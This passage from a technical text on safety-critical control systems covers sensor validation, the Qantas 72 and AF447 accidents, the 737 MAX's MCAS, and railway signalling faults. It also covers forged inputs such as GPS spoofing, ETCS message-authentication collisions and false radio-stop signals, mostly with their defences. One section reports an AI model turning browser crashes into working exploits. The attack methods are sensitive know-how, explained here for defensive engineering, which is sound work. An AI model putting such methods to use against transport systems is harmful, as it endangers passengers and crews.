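Airbus has not explained publicly why L104 was more vulnerable than L103+. Daniels guesses that L104 added a function whose results the other channels did not check, and that the software lacked protections such as triple copies of critical data. The reported switchover doesn't show whether he is right, because a comparison between channels may have worked but acted too late to prevent the movement, or something else may have triggered the switch.

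Two days after the alert, in the mailing-list discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, Ladkin (2025) raised two other possibilities. The hardware used with L104 might be more sensitive to radiation, or the new software might contain an action that depends on easily corrupted data. For example, if new software lowers the nose whenever a certain bit is 1, a flip of that bit moves the aircraft, but the same flip would do nothing in the older software.

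Even a complete proof of L104's source code would have applied only if stored values stayed as the program wrote them. Going back to the old software fixed most of the aircraft without new hardware, so an update can evidently make a computer more vulnerable to the same radiation. Engineers therefore need to repeat the analysis of hardware faults for every new software version, even if the hardware hasn't changed.

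## When inputs are missing or contradict each other

A computer can act on incorrect input even when its memory is uncorrupted. Engineers therefore build checks into the input layer so that the kernel receives either a usable value or a clear signal that none is available. Deciding what the kernel should do without a usable value is easy on a railway but hard in an aircraft.

### Four checks on a reading

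Take a flight control computer that reads the angle of attack from three sensors, 25 times a second. It could apply the following checks, whose limits are only illustrative:

| Check | Accept the reading if | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | It is between −10 and +30 degrees | A reading of 50 degrees | A wrong reading of 26 degrees |
| Age | The sensor took it within the last 0.1 seconds | A broken cable | A stuck sensor that keeps sending fresh messages |
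| Rate of change | It differs from the previous reading by at most 1 degree | A sudden jump | A slow drift |
| Agreement | It is within 4 degrees of the middle of the three readings | A drift in one sensor | The same error in two sensors |

The age check works only if the time stamp records when the measurement was taken. If the receiving computer stamps each message on arrival, an old measurement looks new. The outdated X-ray images in the brain surgery device posed the same danger.

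A computer can respond to a sudden jump in an input either by rejecting the new reading or by moving the value it uses towards that reading in small steps. Limiting the change in this way reduces the effect of a short spike, but if a wrong value gets through, it also slows the return to the correct one.

### The mean and the middle value

With three sensors, the computer also needs a rule for combining the readings. Suppose they are 2.2, 2.3 and 2.5 degrees, and the first sensor then jumps to 50.6:

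| | Before the jump | After the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.3 | 18.5 |
| Middle value | 2.3 | 2.5 |

An error of $x$ degrees in one of three sensors moves the mean by $x/3$, so a large enough error can move it anywhere, but the middle value stays between the readings of the other two sensors.

This protection disappears when two sensors fail in the same direction. If the second sensor also jumps to 50 degrees, the middle value is 50 and the mean is 34.4. Both are useless, and the middle value is the worse of the two. If a sensor drops out, the remaining two have no middle value, and the computer can detect that they disagree but can't tell from the readings alone which one is wrong.

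### Safe defaults

On a railway, unknown counts as occupied. The interlocking may treat a track section as clear only if a valid "clear" message has arrived recently enough:

$$\text{clear} \;\Leftrightarrow\; \text{valid "clear" message received within the last } A \text{ seconds}$$

The signal stays red if a message is missing or garbled, or if a detector is dead. The same rule applies when detectors disagree. If a section has two detectors, the interlocking can require both to report it clear. A false "clear" then happens only if both detectors are faulty at the same time, but a fault in either one can hold up traffic. If each one wrongly fails to report "clear" for one hour in a thousand, the pair will block the section for about two hours in a thousand.

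No assumed angle of attack is safe in the same way. If the computer assumed a low angle, the stall protection would never act, and if it assumed a high one, the protection would push the nose down. The last valid reading is a good guess in steady cruise, but it can be badly wrong a second or two into a sharp manoeuvre.

The computer can instead reject the data and fall back to a simpler control law, as the A330 does, but this leaves the pilots to deal with the problem. On 1 June 2009 ice crystals obstructed the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, an A330 cruising at 35,000 feet. The flight control system, "reacting as designed", rejected the inconsistent air data, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The autopilot disconnected, and a second later the controls changed from normal to alternate law. The aircraft hit the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people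 on board. Rejecting the airspeed data was correct, but it was safe only if the crew could fly the aircraft without it.

### Qantas flight 72

Nearly eight months earlier, on 7 October 2008, another A330 had accepted false data. Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began to send intermittent wrong values, or spikes, marked as valid. The ATSB concluded that the unit had probably labelled one quantity as another, so that an altitude, for example, could arrive as an angle of attack. Such a message is correctly formed, so a format check would not catch the error.

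The A330 didn't use the middle value for this angle, because two of its three sensors can be wrong together. Its primary computers followed these rules instead:

1. Compare the three readings 25 times a second. If one differs from the middle value by more than a threshold for over 1 second, ignore that air data unit for the rest of the flight.
2. In normal operation, use the average of sensors 1 and 2, and limit how fast this average can change.
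3. If sensor 1 or 2 departs from the middle value by more than a threshold, stop using the current readings and hold the last valid value for 1.2 seconds.
4. When the 1.2 seconds are up, take the current average of the two sensors once, without limiting the change or first comparing the readings. Then return to normal operation.

The rules did not handle a short spike followed by another that was present just as the hold ended. The last rule still looks reasonable beside the others, because by the time the hold ended, the computer would already have rejected a unit whose fault lasted longer than a second, and a single short spike would be over.

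Airbus reconstructed the sequence by simulation, looking for sensor values that would reproduce the recorded movements of the elevators:

| Time from start of first spike | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Value in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | Spike | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| Before 1 second | Spike ends | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| About 1.6 seconds | Spike ends | 2.3° | Falls gradually from 26° |

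The two functions that respond to a high angle of attack together moved the elevators 10 degrees nose-down. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's sidestick had no effect on pitch. The limit on the rate of change was meant to keep errors out, but it prolonged this one by slowing the angle-of-attack value's return to 2.3 degrees.

The range check did not help either, because it applied to the average. A reading of 50.6 degrees would have failed a limit of 30, but its average with 2.3 passed. A spike of 60 degrees would have done less harm, because the average would have been about 31 and the system would have switched to alternate law, which disables one of the two functions.

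The aircraft dropped 690 feet. The dive threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously, and another 39 people received hospital treatment. A weaker dive followed less than three minutes after the first. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed 50 minutes after the first dive.

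A330s and A340s had flown over 28 million hours by the end of 2009, and the ATSB found no other case in which this flaw had affected an aircraft's path. One event in 28 million hours is a rate of about $3.6 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour. The certification guidance allowed a rate of up to $10^{-7}$ for a failure of this severity, but Airbus had aimed for less than $10^{-9}$. If the true rate had been $10^{-9}$, the chance of at least one such event in 28 million hours would have been under 3%.

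### Why nobody found the flaw

Airbus introduced the flaw while fixing an earlier problem. The A330 and A340 originally had the same rules as the smaller A320, with no 1.2-second hold. During a test flight in December 1991, the two sensors on one side of an A340 were temporarily wrong at the same time, and the computers rejected the correct sensor on the other side. Airbus redesigned the rules to prevent this. It chose a 1.2-second hold because its engineers considered that the longest the aircraft could safely rely on an old value while manoeuvring. After that, the computer had to take a new value.

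The ATSB explains why several reviews missed the mistake. The manufacturer's list of ways the air data unit could fail did not include repeated spikes. Airbus knew about spikes, but in its experience a flight had very few, if any. It tested the new rules against the problem from the test flight and repeated earlier tests to make sure nothing else had broken. Nobody would have tried two spikes 1.2 seconds apart without already suspecting a weakness there. Regulators did not usually look closely at this kind of change before certification.

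Airbus told ATSB that it had assumed the rules could withstand any failure of a single unit. ATSB found no evidence that anyone had formally stated this in the specification or safety assessment. It doubts that writing the assumption down would have helped much, because the engineers had considered single-unit failures and believed they had covered them.

ATSB thinks that systematically examining different input values in every mode, especially at the transitions between modes, would probably have found the flaw. The junction's proof treated its inputs in a similar way, letting them change to any value at any moment. For the A330, the property to prove would be that one faulty unit can't move the value in use by more than a few degrees. If the model let that unit output anything at each step, the two spikes would be a counterexample about 30 steps long. ATSB was more doubtful about the automated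 safety tools of 2011, but those tools mostly started from lists of known equipment failures, which didn't include this one.

Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off an air data unit that showed the relevant symptoms. When another Qantas A330 had the same fault that December, its crew began the procedure and switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive. Airbus then removed the 1.2-second hold. The new software still averages sensors 1 and 2, but it does more to check that they agree and rejects a sensor for the rest of the flight if its readings oscillate. Qantas's A330s had an interim version by November 2009. Airbus also reviewed how the flight control computers handled other air data and changed the rules for several quantities.

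### Two frozen sensors and a correct one

Seven weeks after the Qantas accident, an A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. Workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without protecting its angle-of-attack sensors, and water had entered at least two of them. David and Sartorius (2011), two of the French investigators, describe in *Hands across the sea* how the water froze during cruise and locked both sensors in place. The Flight Safety Foundation reported their readings as 4.2 and 3.7 degrees.

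The crew were checking systems before returning the leased aircraft to its owner. They slowed down at about 4,000 feet to see the stall protection work, although the Airbus manual required at least 10,000 feet for this check. The captain pulled the stick fully back and waited. The protection never acted, because it depended on the two frozen sensors. The third sensor still worked and triggered the stall warning at 99 knots. The captain responded but could not regain control, partly because the automatic trim had moved the tailplane fully nose-up and he did not move it back.

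Agreement between two sensors is evidence that they are right only if they are unlikely to fail together. If each sensor fails independently once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in a given hour is one in 10 billion. That figure does not apply if a single event, such as hosing down the aircraft, can disable both. The two frozen sensors were on opposite sides of the fuselage, which protected them from being affected by the same disturbed airflow, but water from the same rinse reached both.

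Evidence from a different kind of instrument is harder to corrupt in the same way. When the wings are level and the air isn't rising or sinking, the angle of the nose above the horizon is the angle of attack plus the angle of climb:

$$\text{pitch} = \text{angle of attack} + \text{climb angle}$$

When the stall warning sounded near Perpignan, the aircraft's pitch was 18.6 degrees. If its angle of attack had really been 4.2 degrees, it would have been climbing at an angle of 14.4 degrees, or about 2,500 feet per minute at that speed, which is easy to check with an altimeter. The ATSB lists a comparison between pitch and angle of attack among the features that might have prevented or reduced the Qantas dives. Such a comparison would add the assumptions that the pitch reading is correct and that no vertical gust is distorting the result.

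A sensor frozen at too high an angle can also endanger a healthy aircraft. On an A321, two sensors appear to have frozen this way, and the crew needed to put the aircraft into alternate law to stop the protection from acting on the false readings. Pen Test Partners' *Airbus AoA angle of attack sensor issue* reports that the cockpit had no published procedure for this. In response to an error message, the pilots also reset the unit connected to the third sensor, the one reading correctly.

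### One sensor

Boeing's 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its MCAS software used only one at a time. MCAS adjusted the tailplane to push the nose down when the angle appeared too high. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, the left angle-of-attack sensor failed just after take-off. Fear of Landing's *The BEA Weighs In* reports that the French investigators who assisted the inquiry concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane. The false reading set off the captain's stall warning, and MCAS later activated. The right sensor's reading could have exposed the contradiction, but MCAS did not compare the two.

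Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. Two sensors are enough, even though the software can't tell which is wrong, because pilots can fly a 737 without MCAS. The number of sensors a function needs therefore depends partly on whether the aircraft can do without that function. If it must keep working after one sensor fails, engineers need a third sensor or some other evidence of which one is wrong.

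### A false "clear"

Treating unknown as occupied protects a railway when a signal is missing, but not when a false signal looks valid. On 22 June 2009 a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traces the accident to a track circuit that failed to detect the stationary train.

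A train's axles normally keep a track circuit's signal from reaching the receiver. At Fort Totten, the transmitter had begun to produce an unwanted oscillation. An NTSB letter quoted in the online discussion *WMATA crash track circuits* describes how this oscillation travelled to the receiver through a heat sink, the metal equipment rack and a shared power source. Because it bypassed the rails, the train could not block it. It was strong enough to pass for the real signal and arrived at the right intervals, so the receiver reported the section as clear.

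The train control system stopped sending speed commands to the train it could not detect, and the train came to rest in the faulty section. Stopping is normally the safe response to a missing command, but here it left the train where the system could not protect it from the train behind.

The circuit had been giving false "clear" reports for five days, since workers replaced a component and increased the transmitter's power, according to NTSB findings quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *US Safety Board Determines DC Metro Crash Was Failure*. A similar loss of detection had caused two near-collisions near Rosslyn station in 2005. Railway Track & Structures' *NTSB cites track circuit failure and WMATA's lack of safety culture* reports that an existing test would have identified the faulty circuit before the accident. The NTSB also found that the manufacturer had not supplied a maintenance plan that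 would detect such signals.

An input layer could also look for physically impossible sequences. A train can't leave one section without entering the next, so if a section changes from occupied to clear while the next one stays clear, the input layer can keep treating the first section as occupied until someone has checked the track. This check doesn't catch a wagon that rolls in from an unmonitored siding and is never detected.

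### An empty list

On the morning of 20 October 2017, four trains ran on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales without receiving its temporary speed restrictions. The line has no conventional signals, and trains receive their speed limits by radio. According to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), one train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h, but nobody was hurt.

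The restriction was meant to give people on the crossing enough warning. If they could see a train from 200 metres away, they would have 24 seconds to get clear if it was travelling at 30 km/h, but only 9 seconds at 80 km/h.

Network Rail, which manages the line, explains in a summary with the same title that the signalling computer had restarted automatically the previous evening without loading the speed restrictions, but a display still showed them as ready for transmission. The signallers had no sign that anything was wrong, according to Modern Railways' *Cambrian ETCS failure to be investigated*. RAIB's *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018) reports that the fault was discovered because a driver told a signaller that the limits on the cab display did not reflect the restrictions. The system was meant to handle these restrictions at SIL 4.

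The trains received the same data whether there were no restrictions or the restrictions were missing. A track circuit avoids this confusion because it shows "clear" only when it receives a signal. Each restriction message instead takes away some of the train's permission, so losing a message leaves that permission intact.

Designers can reverse this by allowing a train to run at normal speed only once it has the complete list. The list would carry a version number and a count of its entries, so that the train can tell a valid empty list from a missing one. Until the train has confirmed the current version, it must run at the lowest speed that any restriction could require. The signallers' display should also show what the trains have confirmed, because a display fed from the stored list can show restrictions that the trains have not received.

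### Choosing and recording the limits

A tighter limit catches more false readings but rejects more true ones. On a railway, engineers can usually accept the extra rejections, and sometimes they can avoid the tradeoff. For example, a train with two sensors for the distance to its stopping point can always use the shorter reading. As long as one sensor is working, a fault in the other can make the train stop too early but never too late.

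An aircraft has no such cautious choice, because an angle of attack can be dangerously high or dangerously low. As an example with invented numbers, an engineer might need to set the limit for an aircraft that stalls at 14 degrees, whose protection starts at 10 and whose angle never exceeds 6 in normal flight. The computer averages two sensors and uses a third to check them.

- An 8-degree error in one sensor would move the average by 4 degrees and could trigger the protection in normal flight. Such an error in the other direction would delay the protection until the true angle was 14 degrees, when the wing is already stalling. The agreement limit must therefore be well below 8 degrees.
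- In flight tests, healthy sensors differ by up to 5 degrees when the aircraft flies slightly sideways. The limit must therefore be above 5.
- A limit of 6 degrees satisfies both conditions. The worst undetected error moves the average by 3 degrees, so the protection starts when the true angle is between 7 and 13 degrees.

If healthy sensors could differ by 9 degrees, no limit would work, and the engineer would have to move the sensors, add another kind of measurement or change the protection.

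Designers must also choose how long a disagreement has to last before the computer rejects a sensor. At 25 comparisons a second, a healthy sensor that strays over the limit once in a thousand comparisons would do so about every 40 seconds. Rejecting sensors at the first disagreement would soon leave the aircraft with none. Waiting a second prevents almost all of these random rejections, though a long gust can still cause one. During the wait, the computer needs a value that doesn't depend on the suspect sensor, and the A330's designers made a mistake in how they handled this period.

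A system can wait longer to warn pilots than to act automatically. On the Boeing 737-800, one message appears when the two angle-of-attack readings differ by more than 10 degrees for at least 10 seconds, and another when the two airspeeds differ by more than 5 knots for at least 5 seconds, according to Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)*. Spikes like those on the Qantas flight, each shorter than a second, would not trigger the angle-of-attack message.

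Every one of these limits is an assumption of the kernel's proof. An aviation guideline from 1996, which ATSB describes, calls for developers to state their assumptions explicitly, pass them on to the people who need them and support them with data. For the invented aircraft, the record might include:

| Assumption | Evidence for it | What would contradict it in service |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy sensors never differ by more than 6 degrees for over a second | Flight tests in sideslip and turbulence | The computer rejects a sensor that turns out to be healthy |
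| No single event disables two sensors | A review of wiring, power, icing and maintenance, including washing | Two sensors fail after the same job |
| A sensor that returns to normal after a spike stays normal | The supplier's failure analysis and service records | One sensor produces several spikes in a flight |

Fault reports are useful only if someone collects them. The air data unit involved in the 2008 accident on Qantas flight 72 had malfunctioned in the same aircraft in September 2006, with spurious stall warnings over a 30-minute period. Maintenance staff tested it, found no fault and returned it to service. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) doubts that better records would have prevented the accident, because one earlier episode was not unusual enough to prompt an investigation. It still urged manufacturers to have all reported problems with safety-critical units recorded,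 including those that don't lead to a unit's removal.

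## When inputs are forged

The checks on sensor readings assume that errors are rare and that separate sensors seldom go wrong in the same way at the same time. Neither assumption holds against an attacker, who can choose values that pass the checks.

Suppose a train uses satellite positioning. Its computer predicts each position from the last one and the train's speed, and rejects any reading more than 5 metres from the prediction. An attacker who shifts the position by an extra metre every second will pass every check, and after ten minutes the computer's position for the train will be 600 metres out. Two extra receivers would not help, because the same false signal would reach all three and their readings would match.

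Failure rates are a poor guide too. The pair of spikes that the A330's rules failed to handle occurred once in 28 million flight hours, but someone able to send false readings could produce it at will. Checksums, which are numbers calculated from a message's contents, are similarly weak against forgery. A message altered by random interference rarely still matches its checksum, but anyone who knows the formula can calculate the right checksum for a false message.

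An attacker might try to take over the surrounding software, feed the kernel false data, or force the system into its fail-safe state. A verified kernel protects well against a takeover but not against false data. It can make a forced stop easier, because it stops the system whenever it cannot confirm that continuing is safe.

### Taking over the surrounding software

An attacker who controlled the dispatcher's computer at the junction could hold trains for hours but could not make signals 1 and 2 show green together, because the interlocking's proof covers every sequence of requests.

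Darowski, Peters and Lautenschlager (2026), in *Systematic Cybersecurity Risk Analysis of European Rail Traffic Management System*, identified 191 risks in that system, which includes ETCS. Adding automatic driving software to their model produced only one more risk at the second-highest level, an attack that would keep the motors running. They don't consider this attack a realistic concern, because ETCS can brake the train whatever the driving software does.

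Another, less reassuring reason for the small increase is that an attacker who had broken into the train's internal network could already interfere with the brakes, so controlling the driving software as well would add little. seL4's isolation proof covers a kernel's memory but not the cable between the kernel and the brakes, and the kernel can't block a forged brake command that doesn't pass through it.

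### Feeding the kernel false facts

An attacker who makes section J appear clear while a train stands in it creates the same danger as a wrong-side failure of the track circuit. On an ETCS line, the equivalent is a forged movement authority, the message that permits a train to run to a given point. If that point is beyond a stationary train, automatic train protection will enforce the wrong limit. Darowski and colleagues give this kind of forgery their highest rating for safety damage.

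Aircraft already receive forged signals in normal service. Satellite-navigation spoofing broadcasts counterfeit satellite signals that make a receiver calculate a false position or time. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports a workgroup's estimate that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month. Crews usually notice at once when jamming drowns out the real signals, but they may not notice spoofing right away. This makes spoofing the greater safety risk, according to EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026).

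A terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a map of the ground. If the position is false, the system can warn of a mountain that isn't there, even though its calculation is correct. EASA reports that false "PULL UP" alerts have led crews to climb steeply without coordinating with air traffic control. These alerts also take priority over warnings about other aircraft. *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, also lists missing alerts among the possible effects of interference.

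Collision warnings also depend on radio signals. Researchers triggered false collision alerts and disabled a critical function in certified airliner equipment, according to the University of Genoa's *Serious vulnerabilities discovered in the anti-collision system of airliners*. In *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA classifies one of the weaknesses as reliance on untrusted inputs. If an aircraft's autopilot responds to collision warnings, a false alert could lead to a manoeuvre before the pilot has judged whether it makes sense.

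### Forcing the fail-safe state

A "radio-stop" signal halts Polish trains in an emergency. Over a weekend in August 2023, unauthorised signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). Police arrested two men, one a serving police officer. The following Tuesday, more false signals halted 25 passenger trains. The network operator said in TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms* that passengers had not been in danger.

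The trains had responded correctly to the signal they received, but a railway is not much use if anyone with a suitable radio can stop it. The problem predated 2023. Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* describes a state audit that covered unauthorised radio-stop signals from 2020 onwards. The same audit examined a failure of electronic traffic control in March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. The failure led to the withdrawal of 457 trains and delayed another 1,328, often by more than two hours. Nobody has attributed it to an attack, but it shows how much disruption an attacker could cause without causing a collision.

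ETCS has a similar weakness. Most of its radio messages carry a code that authenticates the sender, but emergency stop commands do not need one. *An Attack Against Message Authentication in the ERTMS Train to Trackside Communication* (Chothia, Ordean and colleagues, 2017) notes that these high-priority messages skip most of the checks, whereas a message cancelling an emergency stop must pass them. This is defensible on safety grounds, because losing a genuine stop command could kill people, while stopping for a false one usually only causes a delay.

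On American freight trains, a forged brake command could cause a sudden stop or a brake failure, and a train whose brakes have failed can't reach its fail-safe state. A device on the last carriage reports to the locomotive by radio and can apply the brakes at the rear. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025) warns that the radio link relies on a checksum and that an attacker could send their own brake commands. CISA knew of no attacks when it last revised the advisory in September 2025. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, says no software fix is planned because the weakness is in the shared protocol. The American railroads' association is working on replacement equipment.

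An aircraft in flight cannot stop safely, so it must rely on backup navigation when its GPS is jammed. On 14 May 2026 an air ambulance struck a mountainside in New Mexico before dawn, killing four people. The US Federal Aviation Administration had warned pilots that the military would be jamming GPS in the area. Funk (2026) reports in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* that a controller gave the crew headings towards an instrument approach and had the jamming switched off. The pilots then said they could see the airport and would land visually, so the controller let the military resume jamming. Investigators do not expect to identify the cause until 2027, and experts told Funk that the loss of GPS alone should not have brought the aircraft down.

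The jamming may itself have been a safety measure. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) reports that some tests at the nearby Army range use counterfeit GPS signals, and that the Army jams the surrounding area so that these signals don't mislead civil aircraft. Losing GPS position is better than receiving a false one, but the crews still need another way to navigate.

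### Authenticated and time-stamped messages

To authenticate a message, the sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender calculates a message authentication code from the message and the key, and the receiver repeats the calculation to check it. An attacker without the key can't work out the right code for a false message, although they could work out the right checksum.

An attacker could still record a genuine message and send it again later. Yesterday's "J is clear" has a valid code, but there may be a train in J today. The message therefore also needs a time stamp or sequence number, and the code has to cover it so that the attacker can't change it. The European railway standard EN 50159 lists seven threats to safety messages. Applied to the junction, they look like this:

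| Threat | Example | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Interference changes "occupied" to "clear" | Error-detecting code |
| Deletion | An "occupied" message never arrives | Sequence number, and a time limit on the last "clear" |
| Repetition | An old "clear" message arrives again | Sequence number or time stamp |
| Resequencing | "Occupied" and "clear" arrive in the wrong order | Sequence number or time stamp |
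| Delay | "Clear" arrives after a train has entered J | Time stamp and time limit |
| Insertion | A message from another junction arrives | Names of the sender and receiver |
| Masquerade | An attacker imitates the detector | Cryptographic authentication |

The strength of authentication depends on the details. EuroRadio, the layer of ETCS that authenticates radio messages, uses a 64-bit code. A random guess has a chance of one in $2^{64}$ of being right. But Chothia and colleagues found that an attacker could exploit a collision, in which two different messages under the same key happen to have the same code. Collisions are much more likely than correct guesses, because every message can match any of the others. Among $n$ messages, the chance of at least one is roughly

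$$\frac{n^2}{2 \times 2^{64}}$$

This chance reaches about 1% at $2^{29}$ (about 540 million) messages. With a 128-bit code, the attacker would need about four billion times as many messages for the same chance.

An attacker who observed a collision could use it, along with weaknesses elsewhere in the system, to forge a movement authority that a train would accept. Chothia and colleagues saw no immediate danger, because trains exchange little data in short sessions. They calculated that someone monitoring every control centre in a country the size of the UK would have a 1% chance of success after 45 days, which works out at about 8% over a year. They recommended a stronger code and warned that the risk would grow if railways used the same link to send more data, such as train diagnostics.

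An earlier formal analysis had shown that these protocols keep the secret key from an attacker, but it left out the details of the cryptography, where the weakness was. ETCS is due to move to a 5G-based radio system with modern encryption, but someone who steals a key will still be able to produce false messages with valid codes. Authentication also can't detect errors from a genuine sender. The false "clear" reports from the faulty track circuit at Fort Totten would have carried valid codes.

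### Filters with verified parsing

A computer has to parse a message, splitting the raw data into fields such as a name and a number, before it can check what the message means. Suppose a message's stated length is 500 characters but it contains only 5. A parser that doesn't verify the length might read 495 characters of unrelated memory or overwrite important data. An attacker might then take control of the computer before any range or authentication check has run.

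One remedy is to place a small filter in front of the kernel to pass on only correctly formed messages. Hardin (2020), in *Verified Hardware/Software Co-Assurance*, built such a filter for messages in a drone application. The filter uses a parser, which works from a table of what may come next at each point in a message. Hardin used a table generator backed by a mathematical proof, proved the filter's data types correct with the ACL2 theorem prover, and tested the filter on sample messages. The same source code can become either software or a hardware circuit.

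The software underneath a verified parser can still be vulnerable. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a compression program whose correctness had been proved in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. Testing it with many unusual inputs exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code every Lean program needs, which the proof didn't cover.

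Like any range check, a filter also passes on false values that fall within its limits. If it accepts altitudes between 0 and 120 metres, it will reject a string of 10,000 digits but pass on a false altitude of 80 metres.

### Different physical sources

The train whose satellite position drifted by 600 metres also has sensors that count the turns of its wheels. If these are accurate to 2% and the train has travelled 12 kilometres since it last confirmed its position, the position calculated from them is wrong by at most 240 metres, so it differs from the false satellite position by at least 360 metres. A correct satellite position would differ by no more than 240, so the computer can reject the false one. An attacker could still shift the satellite position by up to 480 metres undetected if the wheel error were in the same direction. The safety distance behind the next train would have to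 allow for that, or the train would have to confirm its position more often.

Checking one source against another works only if the second doesn't depend on the first. An aircraft's inertial reference system works out the aircraft's position from measured movements, without an outside signal, but some aircraft use satellite positions to correct it. IFALPA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference and Signal Manipulation* (2026), a bulletin from the international pilots' federation, warns that false satellite data can override more robust sensors, and that satellite data may feed other systems not known to depend on it. Two instruments can then agree because both have used the same false signal.

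EASA advises crews to compare their position with ground-based radio beacons and to check satellite time against another clock. When spoofing affected the area around Dallas in 2022, pilots fell back on ground-based navigation and radar guidance. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* reports more than 230 delayed departures. Airports that close their beacons to save money would lose this fallback.

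A receiver can also check for physical signs of forgery. Real satellites are spread across the sky, so turning an antenna strengthens some signals and weakens others. False signals from a single transmitter tend to strengthen or weaken together. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) uses this difference to detect spoofing at low cost. An attacker could try to defeat this method by transmitting from several places, but that attack would be harder to carry out.

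### Limiting what one message can change

Designers can also reduce the damage from a successful forgery. Balises on the track, for example, send messages without authentication. At ETCS Level 1, a balise can send a train its movement authority, so a false authority could cause a collision. Level 2 instead sends movement authorities by radio and uses balises mainly to report location.

Darowski and colleagues counted how many of their 191 risks remained at the highest level under different defences:

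| Defences | Lines at any ETCS level | Level 2 only |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory ones | 68 | 35 |
| Plus optional ones, including the new radio system | 48 | 25 |
| Plus further proposals | 27 | 9 |

Most of the difference between the columns comes from the balises' smaller role. The figures count possible attacks, some of which overlap, and don't measure how likely each one is.

An attacker could use false balises, even ones that give only a location, to gradually shift a train's calculated position so that the train runs past its stopping point. The balises on a train's route are normally known in advance, so the train can brake if one is missing. Darowski and colleagues propose that it also brake when it detects an unexpected one, so that a false balise would delay the train instead of misleading it. The nine risks left in the last row are all ways to disrupt service by jamming or by flooding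 the network with traffic, so an attacker can stop even the best-defended railway in the analysis.

Making it harder to force a stop requires other measures, such as authenticated stop commands, backup radio links and a way to restart quickly. Each involves a tradeoff with safety. For example, if a train ignored stop commands that lacked a valid code, a fault in the key system could make it ignore a real emergency stop command.

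### AI and the surrounding software

Taking over the surrounding software became easier in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 181 of 250 trials, compared with two for an earlier model, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. The test left out some of the browser's usual defences. The model also used a known flaw in the Linux kernel to gain full control of a computer in under a day, for less than $2,000.

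Well-tested programs may hold up better. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer program, reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the model's analysis led to one confirmed low-severity security flaw and about twenty other bugs. Anthropic expects defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, because they can fix flaws before releasing new code, but it warns that the transition may be difficult.

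That transition may be especially hard for railways and airlines, since their equipment stays in service for decades and a flaw in a shared radio protocol can require new hardware on every train. Security-kernel designers assumed that an adversary wrote all the software outside the kernel. That assumption now looks sensible for a timetable computer or a drone's mission software too, and it makes it more important to find and close the few paths around the kernel, such as maintenance connections and the cables to the brakes.

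## When the input comes from a neural network

A driverless train should stop for a person on the track. As a safety property:

$$\text{person within stopping distance} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{brakes applied}$$

The kernel can apply the brakes, but it doesn't control where people stand, so the property fails Rushby's condition that a kernel can only guarantee what it controls. If a camera and a neural network are the only source of the fact, the kernel's proof can establish no more than this:

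$$\text{network reports a person within stopping distance} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{brakes applied}$$

The difference between the two statements is an assumption that the network reports every such person.

An interlocking also depends on its track circuits, but engineers can describe how a track circuit works and list the ways it fails. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a person, so a network learns from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers called parameters. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a network with about 100 layers and over two million parameters that guides an aircraft along a runway. Each image it receives consists of 216,000 numbers. If each number can take 256 values, there are about $10^{520{,}000}$ possible images, and a proof would need a formula that gives the right answer for every one.

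The usual checks on aviation software don't help much with neural networks. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, explains that the current guideline, DO-178C, requires developers to show that software does what its requirements state and nothing else. They do this partly by checking that their tests exercise all of the code. A network's code mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so a single image can exercise nearly all of it without providing any evidence about how the network will handle the next image.

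Engineers can deal with this in four ways. They can avoid needing the fact, sense it again with a simpler method, bound the network's error, or check whether the network is working under familiar conditions.

### Avoiding the need to know

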